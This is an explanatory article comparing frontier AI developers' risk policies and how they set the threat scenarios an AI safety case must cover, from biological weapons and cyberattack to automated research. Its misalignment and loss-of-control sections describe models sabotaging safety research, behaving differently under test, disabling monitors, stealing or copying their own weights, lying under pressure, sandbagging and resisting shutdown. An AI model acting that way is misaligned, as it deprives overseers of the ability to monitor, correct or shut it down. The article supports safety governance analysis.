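# How written risk policies set the threat scenarios that an AI safety case must cover

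## What are a safety case and a risk policy, and how are they connected?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. Researchers and AI companies have recently begun to adapt the practice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

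The same companies also publish risk policies. A risk policy is a developer's statement of which severe AI risks it tracks and what it will do about them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A risk policy applies to all of a company's most advanced models, while a safety case concerns a single system. Before a developer can argue that a model is safe, it has to decide which dangers the argument will address, and it mostly takes that list from its own policy.

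### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the regulations Britain introduced in response. The operator of each installation had to submit a safety case to HSE showing that it managed safety adequately and had cut, or would cut, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

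The UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) define which accidents count as a "major accident", so offshore operators do not decide this for themselves. The list includes fires, loss of well control, the detachment of a diving bell, and any other work accident that involves death or serious injury to five or more people. A list set by law can still suit some companies badly. Managers of drilling companies complained to researchers working for HSE that the 1992 rules were a response to a fire on a production platform, and they doubted that the rules were relevant to drilling.

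*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough". In one illustration from Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable when a system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The 1,000 deaths are a severity floor, the smallest harm that counts. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe catastrophic harm as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The choice of floor matters because an attack that kills 2,000 people would count under the first standard but fall short of the death toll in the second. Early safety cases may have no such number. Buhl and colleagues expect them to rely on objectives stated in words, or on stand-ins for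 risk such as the level of a model's abilities.

The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives through a hierarchy of smaller claims. The simplest kind is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system is safe because it lacks the capability that the harm would require. Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a different argument, for instance that outside controls would stop the model from causing serious harm, or that the model reliably behaves well. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues judged that no well-established methods yet existed to support these alternatives. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

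Evidence consists of observable facts that support the claims, such as test results, reports from people who tried to break the safeguards, and surveys of experts. To make a safety case, the developer must also explain why this evidence bears on the danger in question and why it is sufficient.

Scope, the last component, sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a fixed amount of later improvement in the model, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting, and must write a new case if the model improves beyond that. The scope should also record assumptions, for example that a safeguard will withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions). Buhl and colleagues discuss the choice of dangers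 mainly under objectives, which a developer may restrict to a few kinds of risk. This limits what the case can show, just as restricting users or settings does, so it makes sense to count the dangers a case covers as part of its scope.

It is hard to prove that safety cases make anything safer. HSE found evidence of a substantial fall in offshore risk, but acknowledged that other factors had contributed, including the industry's own efforts after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence either way, and they cite critics who think safety cases create a false sense of assurance.

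### Risk policies

Most risk policies have an if-then form. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer set in advance, then specified safeguards must be in place before the developer goes further. Safeguards include misuse filters, user monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, with first suggesting written risk policies, and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* gives the date as 19 September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, those procedures depended on a model's "AI safety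 level", a scheme modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 2.1* (2025) restated the 2023 commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

A week after Anthropic's policy came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, and it had already been advising several parties on such policies. In its view a good policy answers five questions:

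- Limits: which observations about a model would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe?
- Protections: which protective measures does the developer need in order to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will it catch the warning signs promptly?
- Response: is it prepared to pause if its protections fall behind?
- Accountability: how can others check that it keeps its word, and how does it avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way?

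METR hoped that this conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon should expect the policy to halt development soon, while someone who doubts that they will appear should expect it to impose little burden. But if the tests miss a dangerous capability, the policy's condition is not triggered and the developer does not have to act. METR conceded this weakness when it called the science of such evaluations very new. It also did not offer these policies as a substitute for regulation.

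There was also an exception for a developer that judged other companies' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it. Such a developer might in some circumstances continue scaling itself, but it would have to tell its board, its employees and the state openly that its scaling was no longer safe. This exception involves marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to existing risk, including that from other developers' models. A developer can believe that its model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the existing risk.

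Governments took up the approach in 2024. UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It would also explain how it had set the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, stayed below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

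The signatories did not agree on a common list of severe risks. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, so most of them use the if-then form.

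### Threat models, threat scenarios and thresholds

A threshold needs to be justified by a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by which steps, and how bad the harm would be. METR describes threat models as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. It helps to break the account into four parts. Biological weapons are a useful example because nearly every developer worries about them.

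The actor is the person or group that wants to cause harm. The capability is what the model must be able to do for them, such as explaining laboratory procedures and diagnosing why an attempt failed. The path is the chain of steps from a first question to a finished weapon and its release. The outcome is the resulting harm, perhaps an epidemic that kills thousands. In a threat model for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, the actor may be the AI system itself. In 2023 METR described models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. It mainly considered malicious groups releasing such models, but said that a model might also steal its own weights. It thought it possible that such systems would be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported them.

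A threat scenario is one specific path within a threat model. For example, the threat model of AI-assisted biological weapons includes a scenario in which a novice with a basic science education uses a public chatbot to make a known biological agent, and another in which a team of experts uses the same AI model to design a new agent. The two scenarios involve different actors who need different kinds of help. Meta's policy, which METR excerpts, is organized this way. It states an outcome, the spread of known weapons to less skilled actors, and lists scenarios under it, such as small groups that consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols.

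The capability threshold is narrower still, since it describes only what the model can do. For the novice scenario, the threshold might be that the model gives a novice enough extra help to make a known agent. This extra help is called uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm compared with using only the tools available without the model. Developers define thresholds this way partly because they can test what a model helps people do, but can't run an experiment on whether an epidemic would follow. For example, they can give novices harmless laboratory tasks, with and without the model, and compare the results.

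Under Google DeepMind's policy, as METR quotes it, the company first identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Each step narrows what the policy covers. For example, a threshold about novices doesn't cover experts, so a model could stay below it while giving an expert team real help. A developer worried about both groups needs a threshold for each, or one that covers both.

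### What a safety case adds to a risk policy

Buhl and colleagues see three roles for safety cases alongside risk policies. The simplest is documentation. A developer that promised to test for biological uplift, and to strengthen its safeguards if it found any, can use a safety case to show that it kept that promise for a particular model.

Safety cases also allow a policy to be less specific. A developer writing a policy in 2024 could hardly know which filter or monitoring system would suit a model three years later. Instead of committing to a particular one, it could promise that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk" and use a later safety case to show that they were.

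METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers behind the frontier to adapt. Under it, a company whose model can automate AI research must write a safety case before deploying the model internally, meaning within the company itself. The company may choose its line of argument, but it must show that the model will not cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotage of safety research. Because the company has this choice, someone has to judge whether its argument succeeds. Buhl and colleagues warn, in discussing regulation, that such review is subjective and that inadequate cases might sometimes pass.

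A safety case should also make a policy's assumptions explicit. A policy with thresholds is based on the assumption that a model below all of them poses no unacceptable risk, but developers often leave this unstated. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that, in a safety case, a developer must show that it followed its policy and also justify the policy itself, including its choice of thresholds.

That standard is hard to meet, because the premise holds only if the list of thresholds covers every serious danger. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks because the companies' policies do, which shows how easily one document can adopt another's list. They also consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose model one by one. Someone therefore has to choose which scenarios to assess, and that choice determines what the safety case can establish.

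Suppose a developer shows, with good tests, that its model cannot help a novice make a known biological agent through a public chat service. Then someone steals the weights. The thief may be a state laboratory that already has the experts and wants help with something harder. It faces no filters or monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The actor and the path have changed, so the original argument no longer applies.

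METR treated these dangers separately in its 2023 proposal. A developer that could not stop users from getting help with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. One that could not prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved. A safety case can cover theft if its author plans for it. In its template, METR partly does this by asking testers to try as hard as an attacker with the full weights and code might, including by retraining the model. Such tests could support a claim about a novice with stolen weights, but they would not show what an expert laboratory could do with them unless the developer had included that laboratory in the scope and tested for it.

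## Which threat scenarios do current risk policies name?

Whether a developer has to consider an expert laboratory depends on which actors and dangers its policy names. The latest edition of METR's comparison, from December 2025, lists the threat models in twelve companies' policies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere, whose policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Ten policies cover cyberattack as a separate danger, and six cover automated AI research, in which a model takes over the work of improving AI. Only four cover loss of control or a closely related threat, such as misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or a model copying itself to other computers.

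Two policies have since changed, bringing the counts to six policies for loss of control or misalignment and nine for cyberattack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) covers loss of control, which the company's previous policy did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for misaligned AI but none for cyberattack, which Anthropic had earlier listed as a danger to investigate.

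### Four policies compared

Anthropic has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They are part of its recommendations to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. But it does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers at least these four threat models.

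The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical when it published the framework, so it must halt further development at that level until it has.

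Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear sooner. So far, this tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind assesses residual risk at both tiers but promises a safety case only at the critical one, so whether it must write one depends on where it sets the critical level.

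Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and lists threat scenarios under each. A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, by which Meta means that the model would be a material factor in the outcome. It is critical-risk if further development alone could do so. It is also critical-risk if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario (meaning that the model would be the essential controlling factor) and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting.

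| Policy | Domains | Actors | Outcomes feared | Thresholds in short | Severity floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams; the model itself | Catastrophic attack; sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier; disruption of the balance of power | Significant help to novices; replacing scarce weapons experts; plausible sabotage; replacing research staff or doubling AI progress | No general figure; existential threats or destabilized global systems. For novel weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 |
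| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Novices; experts; the model itself | More frequent terror attacks; millions of deaths from a new agent; cyberattacks at scale; failing oversight of AI | High: meaningful help to novices, automated cyberattacks, an AI assistant for every researcher. Critical: novel weapons, novel cyberattacks, fully automated research | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
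| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | People misusing the model; the model itself | Large-scale attack or manipulation; society less able to manage AI risks | The minimum capabilities needed for a foreseeable path to severe harm | "Severe" harm at critical levels, "significant" harm at tracked levels |
| Meta, version 2 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Low-skilled and high-skilled people, including state actors; the model itself | Mass casualties or financial loss; spread of weapons; inability to test or monitor AI | Substantial contribution to any listed scenario | No figure; large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm |

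An attack that killed 5,000 people would exceed OpenAI's floor. It might well fall short of Anthropic's, since Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt a number from any law. Meta's cyber scenarios refer to "significant financial loss" without giving an amount, so it is unclear whether a ransomware attack that caused $2 billion in losses would count. A developer whose floor has no number must argue both which harms are large enough to matter and what its model can do.

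### Biological and chemical weapons

Many developers have written a threshold for these weapons, so small differences in wording are easy to see. METR quotes the thresholds from Amazon, Microsoft, and version 3.0 of Google's framework.

| Policy and threshold | Who gets the help | Which weapon | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create it | Tools available in 2021 |
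| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Any with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" them make or obtain it, and deploy it | Not stated in the threshold |
| Amazon, critical | Non-experts | Any CBRN weapon | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy it | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | Medium-skilled people, or experts | Known for the medium-skilled, novel for experts | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering it | Not stated in the threshold |
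| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Those in Google's reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta, first outcome | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Known, medium-impact | Substantial contribution to complex laboratory work or to an attack's impact | In uplift studies, existing resources, including AI models |
| Meta, second outcome | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | As harmful as known high-impact agents | Substantial contribution to producing it at scale, or to strengthening a weaker agent | As above |
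| Meta, third outcome | Groups with extensive resources | Novel biological agent | Meaningful acceleration of its development | As above |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Novel, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel for experts; novel or regulated if the model works alone | Enables the expert, or completes the whole process | Not stated in the threshold |

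Current policies differ on whether they cover a model that helps trained virologists produce a known pathogen at scale but is little use to amateurs. Such a model does not meet OpenAI's High threshold, because the virologists are not novices, or its Critical threshold for experts, because the pathogen is not new. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds leave the same gap. Meta's second outcome describes the case almost exactly, and Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, rates some help to an expert with a known agent as a medium risk. A developer using Meta's list would therefore need evidence about expert users of known agents, which a developer using OpenAI's or Anthropic's list could leave out. A reasonable defence of the gap is that experts can often make known agents already and so gain less from a model. But a safety case should support that claim with evidence, especially when another developer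 thinks help with scaling up production matters.

For novel weapons, the policies differ on how much a model must help to meet the threshold. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A model meets it if the team can do everything from designing the agent to dispersing it without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. A model that cut a year from the design work would fall below this threshold if the team still needed such a specialist to turn the agent into a usable weapon. It would probably meet Meta's threshold, because saving a year is a meaningful acceleration. An inability argument under Anthropic's wording can therefore rest on a single essential step that the team cannot complete even with the model, whereas under Meta's wording the developer would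 have to show that the model doesn't speed up any part of the work much.

None of these thresholds gives a number for "meaningful", "significant" or "material" help. If 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 15 percent complete it with one, a developer could call the gain large (50 percent in relative terms) or small (5 percentage points). Setting a figure before the results come in matters more than choosing between "meaningful" and "significant".

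Google's version 3.0 wording, as METR quotes it, sets a level in terms of expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. A small gain in ability could add a great deal of expected harm if many people tried to use it. To argue that a model stays below this level, a developer would need some estimate of how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, whereas under OpenAI's High threshold it could concentrate on what novices can make.

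The choice of baseline can change whether a model counts as providing uplift. If a rival's chatbot already explains a dangerous procedure and a new model explains it equally well, the new model provides uplift against OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. In Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group may use existing AI models, so the measured uplift could be close to zero. A fixed baseline makes an inability argument harder each year as models improve on the tools of 2021, while a moving baseline means a developer can keep reporting little uplift even as the whole industry's models become more dangerous.

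Policies also differ on whether their scenarios include deploying a threat or only creating it. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not release it would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which covers creating a threat. It might not meet Anthropic's or Amazon's thresholds, which include deployment.

xAI uses no such description of an attacker's abilities. According to METR, it requires the deployed system to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. That figure could support a claim about refusals, but it would tell a reviewer little about what someone could do with stolen weights and the refusals removed. Meta also has refusal targets, but they apply after a model has crossed its risk threshold. Its illustrative figures are at least 80 percent refusals or safe responses on BioTIER, a test of questions relevant to biological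 weapons, and 40 percent when testers use a typical set of attacks to get around the safeguards.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Neither threshold depends on the attacker's skill, so OpenAI can test for much of this by running the model alone. Amazon's threshold, as METR quotes it, concerns a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of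 the field. A safety case written to that threshold would also need evidence about what such a person could achieve with the model's help.

OpenAI is also concerned about attacks on itself. A model that could hack well and act on its own for long periods might get past the company's restrictions and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The High cyber threshold therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A safety case that covered only use by outside customers would miss this scenario.

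Meta names three outcomes. The first is the compromise of a network with typical security, much more cheaply or quickly than attackers could manage without frontier AI. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. The third, which few of the policies name, is large-scale fraud and extortion, including long-running romance or investment scams.

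Meta's test for the first two is unusually concrete. It starts with simple hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets ten attempts at each to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If its success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower without further testing. Otherwise, Meta tests it on realistic attacks. A model would count as high-risk if, for example, it completed an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off any standard alarms. This makes the inability argument easy to check, but the argument still assumes that a model that fails simple exercises could not contribute much to a real attack.

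Magic, a smaller developer, also sets a numerical threshold. Its policy, as quoted by METR, lists as one sign of danger a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Anthropic, by contrast, could publish a Risk Report covering all four of its required threat models without assessing cyberattack separately. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and its reports may cover more than the policy requires.

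### Automated AI research

The danger from faster research is indirect. Anthropic fears that it could make every other threat develop very quickly, and OpenAI fears that its oversight would not keep up. Neither company's threshold requires a human attacker, and a minimum severity stated in deaths is hard to apply.

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

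Anthropic has one threshold that a model can meet in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is AI progress running at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. At that rate, two years of progress would take one year. For example, if effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

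A sustained threefold acceleration caused by automation could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold measure. Anthropic also excludes the case in which AI tools do much of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. A developer relying on that exclusion would have to show why the two effects should continue to cancel out.

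Meta treats automated research as a route to loss of control because new capabilities might appear faster than the company can test for them. A model reaches Meta's first checkpoint, which is much lower than full automation, when it consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta then gives it harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior engineer at the company. Version 3.0 of Google's policy, as quoted by METR, has separate levels for accelerating AI progress and for automating the work of Google's research teams.

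### Misalignment and loss of control

Most misuse thresholds describe what a model can help an attacker do. In misalignment scenarios, the threat comes from the model's own actions, so a safety case may have to show how the model would behave.

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and concealing what they do. The threat is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. The same model might meet the threshold as an internal research agent but not as a public chatbot without that access. The safety case would therefore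 have to describe the model's access and tasks, not just its test scores.

Meta bases its scenarios on the failure of two means of control, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. The scenarios include a model that behaves differently under test, one that disables its monitors, and one that learns to avoid detection. Meta does not try to list the final harms that these failures could lead to, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow if people permanently lost control of a system with significant real-world impact. This approach lets Meta test for the failure of a monitor, which it could not do for a catastrophe nobody has foreseen. However, a reader who doubts Meta's assumption has less reason to treat a failed monitor as evidence of catastrophic risk.

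The criterion in Google's version 3.0, as METR quotes it, is whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control. Version 3.1 sets a tracked level for these abilities. Google may accept the risk if its mitigations are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second condition allows an argument based on the model's tendencies even when it has the relevant abilities. Reaching a tracked level does not by itself require a safety case.

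xAI sets a limit on dishonesty. According to METR, its models must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass, which is weak support for any claim that the model can be trusted. OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment itself, and studies related abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests, under separate research categories.

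### Scenarios that few policies name

The policies agree most closely on the scenario in which someone with limited training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. They differ on nuclear and radiological weapons, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA include but Anthropic's current thresholds do not. OpenAI and Meta are still researching the risk. Meta argues that the main obstacle to making nuclear weapons is getting the materials, which a chatbot's expertise would not overcome.

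In METR's list, only Google and NVIDIA cover large-scale manipulation. Version 3.0 of Google's policy describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and labels the threshold exploratory. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination. Only Magic has a full threat model for an AI that supports itself through cybercrime and uses the proceeds to copy itself, though OpenAI and Meta are studying autonomous replication.

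Meta is also investigating "physical autonomy", in which an AI system directs machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, to hurt people or destroy infrastructure. Meta considers the available tests too immature for a formal threshold, so for now a model's ability to control such a swarm would not trigger the framework's safeguards.

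## How do developers choose and justify the scenarios?

Meta leaves drone swarms out of its thresholds because the tests for them are immature. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if it can measure it, so immature tests would be a reason for OpenAI not to track drone swarms either. Measurability is one of five criteria that largely determine what a safety case written under OpenAI's policy has to cover.

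### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI begins by assessing whether a capability could lead to severe harm. It uses its own research and, where it thinks this appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A capability that poses a real risk can become a Tracked Category if the risk meets all five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
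- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above OpenAI's severity floor.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools available as of 2021.
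- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI then writes a threat model for the category and sets capability thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides on changes to the framework after hearing the group's recommendation. The board can reverse that decision. Outside experts may advise, but the framework does not require their approval.

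The fourth criterion's reference to the attacker matters because most known weapons would drop off OpenAI's list if the company asked only whether anyone could already carry out an attack with them. State laboratories could make anthrax long before 2021, so an anthrax attack is not new in itself, but one by a person with a basic science education might be.

OpenAI says that Meta's earlier framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's four criteria are that a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define at least one scenario that it can simulate. A danger that nobody knows how to simulate therefore fails Meta's first criterion, much as it would fail OpenAI's second, which is measurability.

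The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) mostly sets out AI companies' own reasoning, since the Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report describes risk policies as especially valuable for risks that have a credible path to extreme harm, add to what existing tools allow, could be severe on a large scale, and could strike suddenly or irreversibly. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. The report does not include measurability among these criteria. It puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, so a cyberattack costing $50 billion would meet the Forum's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions.

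The Forum also defends the narrowness of the list by arguing that countries generally recognize these dangers, whereas cultural differences may affect how people see other AI risks. This argument is convincing for nerve agents, which international law already covers, but less so for automated AI research, because the Forum itself calls threats from autonomous AI entirely novel and says they lack established methods of assessment.

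### Starting from outcomes or from capabilities

OpenAI applies its criteria to capabilities. It starts with something a model might do, such as finding flaws in software, and asks what severe harm this would allow. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, looks for scenarios that might be sufficient to cause it, and identifies the capabilities or tendencies a model would need in order to contribute. It then designs tests for those capabilities and tendencies.

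In one scenario, for example, a small group carries out complex laboratory work. A model could help by supplying graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and by summarizing technical material for non-experts, and Meta can test for both abilities.

Meta develops its scenarios in workshops with its own staff and, where relevant, outside experts. Meta says that for some risks the outside experts must include government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge. If a workshop produces a new outcome or scenario, Meta designs new tests for it.

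Meta argues for starting with outcomes because they change less than capabilities do. A mass-casualty attack will still be a catastrophe in five years, whatever models can do by then. But people have to think of an outcome before they can work back from it, and Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Starting from capabilities can reveal a danger that nobody had imagined, because developers can ask what someone could do with a model's new skill. But this method can miss harms that require a combination of modest skills. OpenAI partly corrects for this by considering hacking ability together with the ability to act alone for long periods.

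The Forum recommends using both methods. Meta and Google DeepMind work back from harm to capabilities. For loss of control, however, Meta treats failures of control as the outcomes, because it found that many routes to catastrophe involve the same few failures.

### What counts as new

Whether a risk is "net new" depends on what it is compared with. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assesses a model, before considering safeguards. Anthropic could later reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Google might also relax its security levels for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models, provided the available models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

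These explanations concern how much protection a danger calls for more than why it is on the list. But they affect the list in practice, because a developer has less to argue in a safety case about a risk it regards as already present. Google's condition also relies on the absence of known harm, but a widely available model might have helped with an undiscovered plot or one still in preparation.

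Meta uses different baselines to choose scenarios and to test models. To decide whether an outcome belongs in its framework, Meta now asks whether people could bring it about without general-purpose AI. Its uplift studies may instead compare a new model with existing ones. A scenario can therefore enter the framework because AI makes it possible, while each new model still shows little uplift over earlier models.

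The Forum calls the resulting danger "risk creep". Suppose five successive models each cut the cost of an attack by 10 percent compared with the previous model. No single release looks like a large change, but after the fifth the attack costs about 41 percent less than at the start. A fixed baseline would show the whole fall. The Forum objects that fixed baselines could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that they ignore changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

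### Four cases

OpenAI has published no score for any danger on each criterion. Its definitions suggest the following results for four quite different cases.

| Case | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known pathogen | Yes | Yes, by indirect tests | Yes, if the agent could kill thousands | Yes, for a novice | Yes, if the disease spreads |
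| Mass persuasion | Yes | In part | Disputed | Yes, in cost and scale | Sometimes |
| A model resists shutdown | Disputed | In part | Only if it leads to further harm | Yes | Yes, if copies are out of reach |
| Slow erosion of institutions | Yes, in outline | No | Possibly | Disputed | Only at a late stage |

The novice scenario meets all five criteria, though its measurability is less certain than it looks. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and whether it can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. These tests measure help with parts of the work, so OpenAI has to judge how closely the results reflect a novice's chance of completing all of it. It is still right to include the scenario because the possible harm is very large, the tests bear directly on the steps an attacker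 would take, and an attack could happen before better evidence is available.

If a model resists shutdown but runs only on its developer's servers, staff can cut the power, but the harm may be impossible to remedy once the model has copied itself to computers that the developer does not control. Developers can test in a closed environment whether a model tries to disable a shutdown mechanism, though it might behave differently if it recognizes the test. Resisting shutdown does no severe harm by itself, so developers have to explain in the threat model what the AI would do next.

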